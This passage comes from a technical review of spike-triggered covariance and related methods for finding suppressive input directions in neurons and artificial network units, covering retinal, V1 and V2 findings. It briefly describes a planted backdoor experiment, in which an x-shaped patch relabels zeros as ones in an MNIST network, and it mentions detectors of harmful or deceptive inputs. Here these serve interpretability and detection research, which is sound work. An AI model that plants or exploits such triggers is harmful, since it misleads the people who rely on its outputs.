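summed over the bins of the histogram. It is zero when the two histograms match, and it measures how many bits a spike conveys about y. Because the score uses the full histograms, it can detect even the suppressor in the unit c − x₂² + x₂⁴/6, which changes neither the mean nor the variance of the triggered inputs.

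The method assumes that the response depends on a small number of directions, K, combined by any function. The analyst finds the best single direction, then the best pair, and so on, until the score reaches the total information that a spike carries about the input. Physiologists estimate this total by repeating stimuli. For an artificial unit with a non-negative response, one can compute it directly as the average of (r/r̄) log₂(r/r̄), where r̄ is the mean response.

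Searching for too few directions can give wrong ones. In the contrast example, x₃ alone is informative because it indicates the patch's contrast, but it adds nothing once the search includes both x₁ and x₂. Sharpee and colleagues prove that, with correlated inputs, a search for fewer than K directions can return directions outside the relevant subspace. In their photographs, even a random direction often captured 60% of the information.

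With about 50,000 spikes and patches of 900 pixels, MID recovered the simulated filter with an overlap of 0.92. The shortfall from 1 should shrink roughly as D/(2N), where D is the number of dimensions and N is the number of spikes. This formula gives about 0.01 here, but the actual shortfall was 0.08, so it is more useful for estimating how the error scales than how large it is.

The main difficulty is the size of the histograms. With ten bins per direction, two directions give 100 bins and six give a million. The score also has many local peaks, so the search uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse direction to escape one. Park, Archer and colleagues write in *Spectral methods for neural characterization using generalized quadratic models* that MID does not scale in practice beyond two or three filters without further assumptions.

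MID does not label its directions as driving or suppressive. The ratio of the two histograms gives the average response at each value of y, which should peak in the middle for a two-sided suppressor. But in the contrast example the average response rises as x₂ moves away from zero, again because large values of x₂ come from high-contrast images. The analyst has to compare inputs with the same x₁ to see that x₂ suppresses.

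### Ranking directions by information

The information-theoretic version of STA and STC developed by Pillow and Simoncelli avoids the histograms by treating both sets of inputs as Gaussian. After whitening, a direction with triggered mean m and variance s scores

½ (s − ln s − 1 + m²).

For the unit exp(x₁ + x₃²/4 − x₂²/2) from the previous section, x₁ scores 0.50, x₃ scores 0.15 and the suppressor x₂ scores 0.10. The method is guaranteed to work only under the same conditions as STA and STC, so it does not solve the problem of natural inputs.

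It can show that many significant directions matter little. Pillow and Simoncelli applied it to a simulated neuron, the Hodgkin–Huxley model, with 100 input dimensions and about a million spikes. Many eigenvalues differed from 1, but two filters captured 94% of the information. However, the score is an average over all inputs, so a rare suppressor will rank low even if it silences the unit completely whenever it appears.

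### Fitting a quadratic model

Dividing one Gaussian by another gives the exponential of a quadratic function. Park and Pillow, in *Bayesian Spike-Triggered Covariance Analysis*, take this as an explicit model of the unit:

f(x) = exp(½ xᵀCx + b·x + a),

where C is a symmetric D-by-D matrix, b is a linear filter and a is a constant. An eigenvector of C with a positive eigenvalue is a driving direction, and one with a negative eigenvalue is suppressive. Directions that the unit ignores have an eigenvalue of 0.

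For Gaussian inputs with covariance Σ and triggered covariance Λ, the best fit is

C = Σ⁻¹ − Λ⁻¹.

For pixels p and q, this gives −1 for p and 0 for every other entry, which matches the unit exactly. For the varying-contrast inputs, it gives 0.92, 0.11 and 0.27 for x₁, x₂ and x₃, but the correct values are 0.5, −0.125 and 0.

The remedy is to choose C, b and a by maximising the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the observed responses, instead of using the formula. The fit compares predicted and observed responses one input at a time, so if the unit has the assumed form, it converges to the right answer for almost any input distribution. The likelihood also has no false peaks where the fit could get stuck. Park and Pillow tested this on a simulated neuron with four filters, using inputs in which three of 32 pixels were +1 or −1 and the rest were 0. The likelihood fit was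 clearly more accurate than STC on these inputs and indistinguishable from it on Gaussian inputs.

One of their shortcuts is risky for suppressors. To avoid estimating all of C, they fit only a few filters, taking each filter's sign from the Gaussian formula and keeping it fixed. In the contrast example, the formula gives x₂ the wrong sign, and the fit could not correct it. Trying both signs for each filter would avoid this.

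Without such a shortcut, C has D(D + 1)/2 free entries, which is 5,050 for D = 100 and 4.7 million for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. In *Sparse Functional Identification of Complex Cells from Spike Times*, Lazar, Ukani and Zhou (2018) also estimate that the number of measurements needed is on the order of D², and they reduce it by searching for a C built from few filters. Park and Pillow favoured smooth filters, which gave similar accuracy with about a hundredth of the stimuli. Favouring smooth filters works for pixels, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar weights, but the numbers that represent a word in a language model have no such order.

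The *generalized quadratic model* of Park and colleagues replaces the exponential with any suitable function and allows other kinds of noise. With Gaussian noise and no function applied to the quadratic, it is a least-squares fit of the quadratic to the response. The response can then be negative, so the method suits the value z that an artificial unit computes before its ReLU. For white Gaussian inputs, the fitted C is half the expected Hessian. The Gaussian formula can fit poorly on other inputs. In a two-dimensional simulation, it explained 42% of the variance in the response, while a formula suited to the actual inputs explained 99%.

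All of these models can fail when the unit is not quadratic. Fitzgerald, Rowekamp and colleagues (2011), in *Second Order Dimensionality Reduction Using Minimum and Maximum Mutual Information Models*, simulated a visual neuron with two driving filters and four suppressive filters that acted by division, using patches of photographs as inputs. The overlap between the recovered and true subspaces was 0.29 for STC, 0.85 for a quadratic inside a logistic (S-shaped) function, and 0.84 for a quadratic inside a free-form function, fitted by maximising information. Both quadratic models recovered most of the subspace even though neither had the right form for the true response, which was a ratio. For a simpler neuron with only two filters, ordinary MID did best, with an overlap of 0.98 against 0.90 for the logistic model.

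### Why the axes are not the filters

Suppose a unit has two suppressive filters, v₁ and v₂, of length 1 and 60 degrees apart:

r = exp(−½(v₁·x)² − ½(v₂·x)²).

With white Gaussian inputs, STC finds two axes, one along v₁ + v₂ with a variance of 0.40 and one along v₁ − v₂ with a variance of 0.67. If v₁ and v₂ respond to bright bars in overlapping positions, the first axis looks like one wide bar and the second like a bright bar beside a dark one, although the unit has no filter for either pattern.

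More data cannot help, because with u₁ and u₂ as the two axes, scaled to length 1,

(v₁·x)² + (v₂·x)² = 1.5(u₁·x)² + 0.5(u₂·x)²

for every input x. Infinitely many other pairs of filters give the same sum. This is the *rotation ambiguity*, and for squared filters no experiment on the unit's inputs and outputs can resolve it.

Driving filters can also distort suppressive ones. If v₂ drives the unit and v₁ suppresses it, the eigenvectors of C must still be perpendicular, so each is tilted 15 degrees from its own filter, away from the other filter. The recovered suppressive filter is therefore missing part of what the true one shares with the driving filter. This shared part could be important for a detector, for example if harmful requests and the harmless ones that resemble them share many properties.

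The ambiguity matters less if the goal is only to lower the response. In a purely quadratic model, a change along the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue lowers the quadratic term more than any other change of the same size, including one along v₁ or v₂. But that eigenvector may combine two unrelated properties, which makes it hard to interpret or to recognise in an ordinary input.

Lochmann and colleagues chose among the equivalent descriptions of the space that STC found by assuming that each filter covers a small region of the image. They searched the driving and suppressive spaces separately for the most compact filters. This assumption is plausible for neurons early in the visual system, and less so for a unit that responds to the topic of a sentence.

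### Fitting the parts directly

Rectified filters avoid the ambiguity of squared ones. The response ReLU(v₁·x) + ReLU(v₂·x) has kinks exactly where v₁·x = 0 and v₂·x = 0, and rotating the filters would move these kinks. A model built from rectified *subunits*, each consisting of a filter and its own nonlinear function, can therefore recover the filters themselves.

The *nonlinear input model* of McFarland, Cui and Butts (2013), in *Inferring Nonlinear Neuronal Computation Based on Physiologically Plausible Inputs*, has the form

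r = F(Σ wᵢ fᵢ(kᵢ·x)),

where each kᵢ is a filter, each fᵢ is usually a rectifying function, and each weight wᵢ is +1 for an excitatory subunit or −1 for a suppressive one. F is a smoothed ReLU. The fitting procedure improves the filters while holding the functions fixed, then the functions while holding the filters fixed, and repeats. Comparing predictions on held-out data shows how many subunits to include.

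McFarland and colleagues simulated a retinal neuron with one input for increases in light and another for decreases. STC found the plane containing the two inputs' filters but returned mixtures of them, and a quadratic model needed three filters to approximate the response. The nonlinear input model recovered both true filters, and its advantage in prediction grew as the inputs became more heavy-tailed. When a simulated neuron squared its inputs instead, the nonlinear input model represented each squared filter as an opposing pair of rectified ones, so the quadratic model needed fewer filters.

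The likelihood here can have several peaks, so a poor starting point may give a poor fit, but McFarland and colleagues found this manageable in practice. They suggest first fitting a quadratic model to find the subspace and starting values. Fitting time grows only linearly with the amount of data, the number of dimensions and the number of subunits.

The nonlinear input model is a neural network with one hidden layer. It can exactly represent the unit 2 + ReLU(w·x) − ReLU(v·x) from the previous section, including the suppressor v, which projecting out the STA had removed. For a unit many layers deep, the model is a simplified copy, and its subunits may not correspond to anything inside the network.

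Convolutional methods reduce the number of parameters by assuming that the subunits are copies of one filter at different positions. Vintch and colleagues proposed a model of this kind for the visual cortex. Wu, Park and Pillow, in *Convolutional Spike-triggered Covariance Analysis for Neural Subunit Models*, showed how to fit a related one from the STA and STC. The response is

r = g(Σ wᵢ f(k·xᵢ)),

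where xᵢ is the part of the input at position i and the pooling weight wᵢ is negative where the subunit suppresses. In one simulation, a filter of 8 numbers and 33 pooling weights replaced the 820 free entries of a full quadratic matrix.

The fast version uses quadratic subunits, and repeating the filter resolves the rotation ambiguity. Wu and colleagues prove that a single repeated filter is unique, apart from shifts and scaling, if no frequency is missing from the filter or the weights. But with several types of subunit, their proof requires all types to have the same pooling weights and the same sign, so it does not cover a unit with one type that drives it and another that suppresses it. The fast version also assumes Gaussian inputs, and it was notably less accurate when the true subunits were S-shaped instead of quadratic.

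Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a large table as the product of two smaller ones with no negative entries. *Inference of neuronal functional circuitry with spike-triggered non-negative matrix factorization* applies this to the stimuli that preceded a retinal neuron's spikes, describing each stimulus as a combination of a few recurring patterns, which serve as subunit filters. *Inference of nonlinear receptive field subunits with spike-triggered clustering* sorts the same kind of stimuli into overlapping groups, one for each subunit. Both methods find patterns that are present when the unit responds, so they are poorly suited to finding suppressors, which are mostly absent then. They might work better on inputs that contain what drives the unit but produce an unusually low response.

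Subunit models usually add and subtract the outputs of their subunits, but some suppression divides the response instead. *Divisive suppression explains high-precision firing and contrast adaptation in retinal ganglion cells* presents a model that multiplies the excitation by a second term, which falls below 1 when the input matches the suppressive filter in either polarity. Fitting both a subtractive and a divisive model to the same unit and comparing their predictions on new inputs can show which describes it better.

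The table compares the methods. D is the number of input dimensions.

| Method | Inputs allowed | Number of directions | Sign of influence | Filters or only their span | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STC | Gaussian, whitened if correlated | Many | Yes, except for some one-sided filters | Span | More than D/(1 − s)² triggered samples for a suppressive variance s |
| Maximally informative dimensions | Any | Two or three in practice | Only from the fitted response curve | Span | Grows exponentially with the number of directions |
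| Information-theoretic STA/STC | Gaussian, whitened if correlated | Many, ranked | From the mean and variance along each direction | Span | Similar to STC, often somewhat less |
| Generalized quadratic model | Any, if fitted by full likelihood | Many | Yes, from the eigenvalues of C | Span | Order of D², less with few or smooth filters |
| Convolutional subunit model | Gaussian for the fast version | Many copies of a few filters | Yes, from the pooling weights | Filters, with proof only when all types share a sign | Low, because the copies share parameters |
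| Nonlinear input model | Any | About a dozen in published fits | Yes, from the weights of +1 and −1 | Filters, if the subunits are rectified | About D parameters per subunit |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | White noise in the retinal study | Several | Finds driving parts only | Filters | No general rule |

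## What recordings from neurons have shown

Physiologists have used covariance analysis and related quadratic models to find suppressive directions at three early stages of the visual pathway: the ganglion cells that carry signals out of the eye, the primary visual cortex (V1), and the next cortical area, V2. Their best experiments also added one of these directions to a stimulus that drove the neuron and measured how far the response fell.

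### Retinal ganglion cells

Schwartz and colleagues analysed a recording from one salamander ganglion cell. The whole screen flickered at random between two brightness levels, changing 33 times a second. Each stimulus was the last 60 brightness values, or about 1.8 seconds of flicker. Of about 80,000 stimuli, 623 produced a spike.

Four eigenvalues fell below the range expected by chance. Their eigenvectors, the suppressive filters, put most of their weight on the flicker just before the spike, as the driving filter did. The other eigenvectors spread over the full 1.8 seconds and had no visible pattern.

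A ganglion cell from a macaque monkey had only two suppressive axes, even though its recording contained 36,430 spikes, nearly 60 times as many as the other cell's. The amount of data alone therefore can't explain the difference in the number of axes.

The suppressive filters also helped to explain why the salamander cell's spike-triggered average (STA) had a slower time course at a contrast of 8.5% than at 34%. A cell with one fixed driving filter and no suppression would not show this change. Schwartz and colleagues fitted a model in which the suppressive filters divide the response and can lie at any angle to the driving filter. If a suppressive filter is not perpendicular to the driving filter, it shifts the STA away from the driving filter. The shift is larger at high contrast, because at low contrast a constant in the divisor outweighs the suppressive terms. Spikes simulated from the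 fitted model showed much the same change in the STA as the real ones. A single driving filter can therefore account for the change, but the researchers had fitted the model to both contrasts, so they did not test it by predicting new data.

### Opposite directions in V1

The standard models of V1 neurons contain no suppressive filters. In these models, a *simple cell* has one driving filter, and a *complex cell* has two, whose outputs it squares and adds. The complex cell model is called the energy model. Touryan, Lau and Dan (2002), in *Isolation of relevant visual features from random stimuli for cortical complex cells*, used a related method on complex cells in cats. They found two driving filters in most cells and no suppressive ones, as the energy model predicts.

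Rust and colleagues got a different result from 59 neurons (18 simple and 41 complex) in anaesthetised macaques. They measured each neuron's preferred orientation, then showed the animal 8 to 32 parallel bars at that orientation. Every 10 milliseconds, each bar turned black or white at random. A stimulus was the 16 frames before a spike, so it had at most 512 dimensions. Recordings lasted 15 to 80 minutes per neuron and produced about 55,000 spikes on average.

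Suppressive filters appeared in 41 of the 59 neurons, including more than half of each type. One simple cell had three driving filters in addition to its STA, and four suppressive filters. Its driving filters all responded most strongly to bars moving in one direction, and its suppressive filters to bars moving in the opposite direction. The two groups covered the same positions on the screen and the same period before the spike. One complex cell had seven driving and seven suppressive filters, and its suppression arrived slightly later than its excitation. Direction-selective complex cells tended to have the most suppressive filters.

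Some cells that responded equally to both directions also had suppressive filters. These filters often responded best to a different bar spacing or flicker rate than the driving filters did.

This selectivity counts against a common theory of division in the visual cortex, in which the divisor pools many kinds of stimulus and adjusts a neuron's overall sensitivity regardless of the stimulus. Rust and colleagues argue that suppression by the opposite direction also helps determine which stimuli the neuron responds to.

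The suppression was also strong. When the driving filters were most active, the strongest suppression reduced the response by 63% on average compared with the weakest. The researchers fitted the formula with E and S from the first section and found that division had a larger effect than subtraction in almost every cell. Leaving out either one made the fit significantly worse. The formula accounted for more than 99% of the variance in most cells, but it was fitted to 289 average firing rates from the same recording, so this figure is weak evidence of how well the model would predict responses to new stimuli.

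The response fell as the input moved away from zero in either direction along each suppressive filter. This symmetry is partly a result of projecting out the STA, which makes the spike-triggered inputs average zero in every remaining direction. A one-sided suppressor would shift that average, so V1 neurons may have one-sided suppressors, like those in a ReLU network, that this analysis could not detect.

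### Playing the filters back

Rust and colleagues also tested the filters from some of the complex cells by turning them into short movies and showing them to the neuron they came from. The energy model predicted that one cell would respond weakly to its sixth driving filter, but the cell responded strongly, as the full model had predicted.

To test suppression, they mixed a movie of the strongest driving filter with one of the strongest suppressive filter, varied the contrast of each, and measured the average response. Adding the suppressive movie lowered the response at a given driving contrast, or raised the driving contrast needed for the same response. A model with only driving filters did not predict this, while the full model described it well.

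This experiment is much stronger evidence than a low eigenvalue, since it compares the same driver with and without the suppressor. It is like adding a suspected suppressor to an input that a detector already flags. However, the published example comes from one neuron. The movies also had less contrast than the original bars, and the model got the firing rates wrong until the researchers multiplied its driving and suppressive signals by 5. The analysis had found a direction that suppressed the cell, but a model fitted to responses to noise stimuli could not predict by how much under other conditions.

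### Other orientations, two eyes and natural images

Rust and colleagues could not have found suppression by bars at other angles, because all the bars had the neuron's preferred orientation. They suggested that such suppression might be the main kind in cells with no preferred direction.

*Excitatory and suppressive receptive field subunits in awake monkey primary visual cortex* reports that kind of suppression. Covariance analysis found up to nine filters per cell, including one or two dominant driving filters and several weaker ones, some driving and some suppressive. The weaker driving filters preferred similar orientations to the dominant ones but covered a larger area, which helps the cell tolerate small changes in position and angle. The suppressive filters preferred orientations 45 to 90 degrees away from those of the driving filters.

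Physiologists already knew that stripes at right angles to a V1 neuron's preferred orientation reduce its response to the preferred stripes, an effect called *cross-orientation suppression*. The suppressive filters may explain this effect. Perpendicular stripes are probably not the only suppressive inputs, since *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* found that the least activating inputs of macaque V1 neurons are not limited to perpendicular orientations.

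Suppression also plays a part in depth perception. To judge depth, the brain has to match each point in the left eye's image to the corresponding point in the right eye's. Many wrong pairings look similar enough to drive a neuron that responds to matches. Covariance analysis of V1 neurons has found suppressive elements that reduce the response to these false matches. *“What Not” Detectors Help the Brain See in Depth* proposes a model in which V1 neurons supply evidence against some interpretations of a scene as well as for others. The paper argues that this explains properties of V1 neurons that were puzzling when researchers assumed the neurons only detected matching features.

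V2 neurons are harder to study with noise, because many respond to combinations of edges across a range of positions. One solution is a convolutional model, which applies the same quadratic filter at many positions. When fitted to 80 neurons in awake macaques viewing natural images, the model had an average of 7.6 driving and 5.8 suppressive features per neuron. The suppressive edges tended to be roughly perpendicular to the nearest driving edges.

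On movies not used for fitting, the model's predictions were 3.9 times as good as those of a convolutional model without the quadratic terms, and 50% better than those of a quadratic model that did not repeat its filter across positions. Removing the quadratic terms removes driving features as well as suppressive ones, so the first comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from suppression.

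A separate comparison isolated the effect of the suppressive features, but it measured the *sparseness* of the predicted responses rather than their accuracy. Sparseness is high when a neuron responds strongly to a few images and hardly at all to the rest. Including the suppressive features made the predicted responses more than eight times as sparse. Giving the suppressive edges random orientations reduced the sparseness, so their orientation relative to the driving edges mattered.

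Covariance analysis and quadratic models return perpendicular axes, so they can exaggerate these differences between driving and suppressive filters. But many patterns are perpendicular to any given filter, and the methods aren't biased toward any of them, so the constraint doesn't explain why so many suppressive filters in V1 are tuned to the opposite direction of motion.

### How weak a suppressor the data could reveal

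Rust and colleagues tested how the number of filters found depends on the number of spikes by analysing different amounts of data from three neurons, which had fired between 143,000 and 230,000 spikes. The effect was large enough for them to conclude that Touryan and colleagues probably missed the suppressive filters because they had recorded fewer spikes. A difference between cats and monkeys is still a possible explanation.

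The formula for the edge of the noise range, 1 − √(D/n), gives a rough idea of how much each recording could have missed. The last column shows how far a suppressor must reduce the variance of the triggered inputs before its eigenvalue falls below that range.

| Recording | Spikes per dimension | Smallest visible reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|
| Salamander ganglion cell | 10 | 31% |
| V1, minimum that Rust and colleagues accepted | 50 | 14% |
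| V1, average neuron | 229 | 7% |
| V1, the neuron with 230,000 spikes | 898 | 3% |

The salamander figure is slightly too high, because Schwartz and colleagues discarded some dimensions before the analysis. Even so, the cell's four suppressors must have been strong, and it could have had several weaker ones. The 18 V1 neurons without significant suppressive filters may also have had weak ones that went undetected. Rust and colleagues describe their counts as lower bounds.

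### False suppressors in real recordings

The analysis can miss a real suppressor when there are too few spikes, and it can also find false ones, for example because of the stimulus. Gaussian noise has low contrast and made V1 neurons fire too little, so Rust and colleagues used black and white bars instead. Suppose two bars have brightness p and q, each either +1 or −1, and a neuron responds with (p + q)². It fires only when the bars match, so p − q is zero for every spike. The variance along p − q therefore falls to zero, which makes p − q look like a perfect suppressor. But the neuron's response depends only on p + q, and with Gaussian inputs the variance along p − q would not change.

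Rust and colleagues occasionally saw suppressive filters made of a few isolated bars, and simulations confirmed that binary stimuli can produce them. To correct for this, they sorted the stimuli into ten groups by how strongly they activated the driving filters. Within each group, they rescaled the stimuli to have equal variance in all the other directions and searched for suppressors again. They also used Gaussian noise to test six neurons that responded to it well enough. Binary and Gaussian stimuli gave similar numbers of filters, and the matching filters were more alike than expected by chance.

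Eye movements can also create false filters. Small movements continue even under anaesthesia, and each one shifts the neuron's filter across the screen, so a neuron with one filter behaves like a neuron with several overlapping filters. To estimate the movements, Rust and colleagues recalculated the filter positions from successive 2.5-minute stretches of the recording. The position varied by 0.09 degrees for one simple cell, about half a bar width, and by 0.17 degrees for one complex cell, about two bar widths.

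They then simulated a standard simple cell and a standard complex cell with these movements and recovered only the filters they had built in. When they made one of the movement traces four times as large, a false filter appeared in the simulated simple cell. Movements that large would also sometimes carry the neuron's receptive field (the part of the screen it responds to) off the bars and reduce its firing. They found no simulated movements that produced more than four filters while keeping the firing rate as steady as in the recordings. Eye movements are therefore unlikely to explain the many filters in their V1 neurons.

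The pause after each spike is harder to rule out as the source of the suppressive filters in the salamander cell. According to Rust and colleagues, the false filters it produces look like delayed copies of the strongest driving filters, or like their rate of change over time. They almost never saw this in V1, where the suppressive filters of direction-selective cells preferred the opposite direction. In the salamander cell, the suppressive filters lay in the space spanned by delayed copies of the driving filter.

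Schwartz and colleagues point out that this fits a model of the retina in which delayed copies of the driving signal control the cell's sensitivity. But they also list the way the cell generates spikes as a possible cause. The flicker changed only every 30 milliseconds, so a pause of a few milliseconds after each spike probably had little effect, though a slower recovery could have contributed. The V1 recordings are stronger evidence that the stimulus itself suppresses the neuron.

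### A suppressive axis does not identify an inhibitory cell

Schwartz and colleagues warn that their filters only define a subspace and don't correspond to individual neurons, so a suppressive filter can't be assumed to represent an inhibitory neuron connected to the one under study. Inhibition from other cells could cause the suppression, but so could chemical changes inside the cell or *synaptic depression*, in which a connection weakens as it is used.

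The timing of suppression can narrow down its possible causes. Smith, Bair and Movshon (2006) found that cross-orientation suppression in macaque V1 begins substantially earlier than suppression from stimuli outside the receptive field, which makes feedback from higher visual areas an implausible cause. They concluded that the suppression comes either from the signals arriving in V1 or from fast neurons within V1. If it comes from the arriving signals, a suppressive filter may not correspond to any inhibitory neuron in V1.

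Driving filters don't correspond neatly to a neuron's parts either. Rust and colleagues simulated a complex cell made from ten subunits, in five pairs at neighbouring positions. Covariance analysis returned filters very similar to those of a real complex cell, but they were mixtures of the subunits. *Computations that sustain neural feature selectivity across processing stages* addressed such mixing by describing each neuron's quadratic filter as a combination of edge detectors, and found that curved edges gave the best fit. This makes the result easier to relate to a circuit, but it depends on knowing what kind of parts to look for.

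### What carries over to artificial networks

An artificial unit has no spiking noise and no pause after each response, and its input shifts only when the experimenter shifts it. Only computing power limits the number of trials. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions, so at 229 samples per dimension, the average in V1, the analysis would need about 34 million triggered samples. Collecting that many is possible with a network but far beyond what a neuron could provide in 80 minutes.

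In an artificial network, the experimenter can also look for the cause of the suppression by using the weights to trace a suppressive axis back to the earlier units that carry it, switching those units off, and checking whether the suppression disappears. Physiologists have had to infer the cause from timing and the shapes of the filters.

Text, however, consists of discrete words, so it can produce the same kind of false suppressor as the black and white bars. Adding Gaussian noise to the numbers that represent the words avoids this, but the resulting inputs no longer correspond to any text.

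The choice of stimulus is the hardest part of the method to transfer to neural networks. Rust and colleagues could describe each stimulus with a few hundred numbers because earlier research had shown that V1 neurons respond to oriented bars, and because they could measure each neuron's preferred orientation first. Nobody knows of a similarly short list of properties for a unit that responds to deception. An experimenter could choose a few hundred plausible properties and vary only those, but would miss any suppressor outside the list, just as parallel bars could not reveal suppression by bars at another angle.

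## Noise experiments on artificial networks

A single graphics processor can run a million small noise images through an image network in about two minutes. In their longest recordings, which took 80 minutes, Rust and colleagues could show a neuron only about half as many stimuli. Several researchers have used this speed to study artificial units the way physiologists study neurons, but mostly to find out what drives the units.

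### Averages of noise images

Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, trained a small convolutional network that correctly classified 99.2% of the handwritten test digits in MNIST. They gave it a million images of white noise and averaged the ones it assigned to each digit. Each average is a spike-triggered average (STA) for a unit with a yes-or-no output, and the averages for 0 to 7 looked like their digits.

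They measured how much the averages had captured by using them as templates. They multiplied each test image by each of the ten templates, pixel by pixel, and chose the digit whose template gave the largest sum.

| Templates | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10% |
| Noise averages from the convolutional network | 25.8% |
| Noise averages from logistic regression | 47.6% |
| Averages of real training digits | 63.1% |
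| The actual weights of the logistic regression | 83.8% |

Logistic regression is a useful check because it has one linear filter per digit and no hidden layers. Its noise averages did much worse than its weights, so even for a linear classifier, a million noise images gave only an imperfect copy of the filters. One reason is that each average also depends on the filters of the competing digits.

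These templates contain some information about suppression, since brighter pixels in their dark regions make the network less likely to choose that digit. But this suppression is only the negative side of the driving filter. If a pattern suppresses the choice in both its positive and negative versions, it doesn't show up in an average because the two versions cancel.

The same cancellation can hide a pattern that excites a unit whether it is added to the input or subtracted from it. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) reports a simulation of an energy unit, which responds equally to an image and its negative. The STA had a correlation of only 0.061 with the true filter, while the leading STC direction had a correlation of 0.989. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) found similar units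 in the trained image network VGG-19, whose response hardly changes when the light and dark stripes of a pattern shift.

One of Borji and Lin's experiments came close to testing for a planted suppressor. They put a small x-shaped patch in the top-left corner of half the zeros in the training set and relabelled those images as ones. The trained network then classified patched zeros as ones, and its noise averages showed strong activity where the patch had been. The patch lowers the score for 0 relative to the score for 1, but it might do so by suppressing 0 or only by driving 1. The predicted labels don't show which, because either would change the winning digit. Comparing the score for 0 with and without the patch would show whether the patch suppresses it.

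Borji and Lin also raised the activity of units inside the network. Raising it in the second convolutional layer made the network better at recognising a noisy 3 but worse at recognising a noisy 0 or 1. Some of that layer's units therefore make the network worse at recognising 0 and 1, although they did not identify the input patterns responsible. They define STC, which might have found these patterns, but leave its use to future work.

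### Covariance analysis of trained units

Richert, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Fundamental principles of cortical computation*, ran STC on a trained network, a four-level model of the visual cortex. It had learned from nature documentaries, without labels, by predicting its next inputs. The researchers analysed first-level units that they call Complex cells, using 500,000 random colour frames of 10 by 10 pixels, or 300 numbers each. For four example cells, they show the five strongest driving components, the three strongest suppressive ones and a plot of the eigenvalues. The suppressive components differed from the driving ones in position or preferred pattern.

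Richert and colleagues call the driving components significant, but they describe no shuffle test for either the driving or the suppressive components. Any covariance matrix has three lowest eigenvalues, so the analysis would produce three suppressive pictures even for a cell with no suppressors. The sizes of the eigenvalues are more informative. With 500,000 equally weighted Gaussian samples in 300 dimensions, chance would produce eigenvalues between about 0.95 and 1.05. If weighting by graded responses cut the effective number of samples to a third, as it does for a plain ReLU, the range would be about 0.92 to 1.09. A suppressive eigenvalue well below that range would be hard to attribute to chance.

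A suppressive component could still be a false axis like the plain ReLU's, because Richert and colleagues did not remove the STA. Comparing each suppressive component with the STA would detect this. The differences they report between suppressive and driving components are a weaker check, because perpendicular eigenvectors always differ in some way.

Real suppression is plausible in this model, however, because its design includes two possible sources. Each Complex cell takes a weighted sum of simpler units, and some weights can be negative. The simpler units also compete. Only about 70 of every 400 can be active at once, and an active unit reduces the input to others with similar filters. Anyone with the trained model could trace a suppressive component to these sources.

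A later study, *Reconstructed spatial receptive field structures by reverse correlation technique* (2021), used VGG16, a standard image classifier with 13 convolutional layers in five blocks. It describes an average and a covariance weighted by each unit's activation, which are the same quantities as the STA and STC. The researchers separately measured each unit's preferred orientation and stripe width with striped images. In the third and fourth blocks, the receptive fields from the covariance analysis predicted these preferences.

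That is good evidence that covariance analysis can find what drives a unit some way into a deep network. The study's abstract doesn't mention suppressive axes, and predicting a unit's preferred stripes doesn't test whether the analysis can find them. *Is deep neural networks useful for understanding visual perception?* (2022) also applied reverse correlation to VGG-16. It found receptive fields similar to those of cortical neurons, but concluded that the method has limitations.

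As of late 2026, there appears to be no published study that uses STC to measure and test the suppressive subspace of a unit in a modern image network, or that applies STC to a language model at all.

### Trained units with a quadratic formula

Suppression is easier to establish when the trained unit is itself a quadratic function. Berkes and Wiskott (2005), in *Slow feature analysis yields a rich repertoire of complex cell properties*, trained such units on image sequences. The training method, slow feature analysis, looks for functions of the image whose output changes slowly over time. Each unit has the form

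y(x) = ½xᵀHx + f·x + c,

where H is a symmetric matrix, f is a linear filter and c is a constant. The matrix of second derivatives is H at every input, so the expected Hessian is also H. STC with Gaussian noise would only estimate a matrix that the experimenter already has.

Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the analysis and interpretation of inhomogeneous quadratic forms as receptive fields*, developed ways to interpret such units. One is to find the input x⁺ that gives the highest response among all inputs of a fixed length r. Another is to find the unit's invariances, the changes to x⁺ that barely affect the response. For one unit in *Analysis of inhomogeneous quadratic forms as receptive fields*, these were changes in the pattern's phase, rotation, position, curvature and size.

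The same geometry can separate suppression from a mere loss of drive. Start at x⁺ and move in a perpendicular direction w (of length 1) while keeping the input's length fixed. The second derivative of the response is

wᵀHw − x⁺·(Hx⁺ + f)/r².

The second term is the response lost because the input now contains less of x⁺, and it is the same for every w. The first term depends on w, and if it is negative, w lowers the response by more than that loss. Invariances are the directions where the two terms nearly cancel, and the strongest suppressors are at the other end of the ranking.

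*Slowness as a computational principle for the visual cortex* reports that the trained units showed three kinds of suppression also found in V1. End-inhibition and side-inhibition reduce the response to a pattern that is too long or too wide, respectively. In non-orthogonal inhibition, the suppressive orientation is not perpendicular to the preferred one. Nobody built these effects in, so training alone can produce suppressive directions in artificial units. But these units are quadratic by design, unlike units in a deep network.

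### Recovering subunits that the experimenter built

A simulated cell with known parts allows a direct test of whether noise can reveal them. In *Revealing structure components of the retina by deep learning networks*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2017) simulated a retinal ganglion cell with five subunits and trained a convolutional network to predict its responses to 600,000 noise images. Some of the network's filters started from random shapes and converged on the five true subunits, while the surplus filters stayed close to zero. The network's predictions correlated with the cell's responses at up to 0.70.

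A second experiment, from *Revealing Fine Structures of the Retinal Receptive Field by Deep Learning* (Yan, Zheng and colleagues, 2018), varied the number of filters. It used a cell with four subunits, each covering 2 by 2 pixels. A network with one filter learned roughly the cell's STA. A network with four filters recovered the subunits, and when a fifth filter was added, it contained only noise.

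These experiments address the rotation ambiguity, since the networks recovered the actual filters rather than mixtures of them. They do not show that the method can find suppressors, because the simulated cells pooled the rectified outputs of subunits, none of which was suppressive.

Yan and colleagues also trained networks on recordings from salamander ganglion cells. One cell responded to darkness, as did most of the features its network learned. A few features responded to light, and the researchers interpreted these as inhibition. That interpretation is correct only if the connection from each of these features to the output is negative, because with a positive connection light would help to drive the cell.

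The same procedure could work on a unit deep inside an artificial network, where the suppressive filters would be those with negative connections to the output. The experimenter could first test the method by adding a suppressive subunit to the simulated cell and checking whether training recovers it.

### Why white noise fails in deep layers

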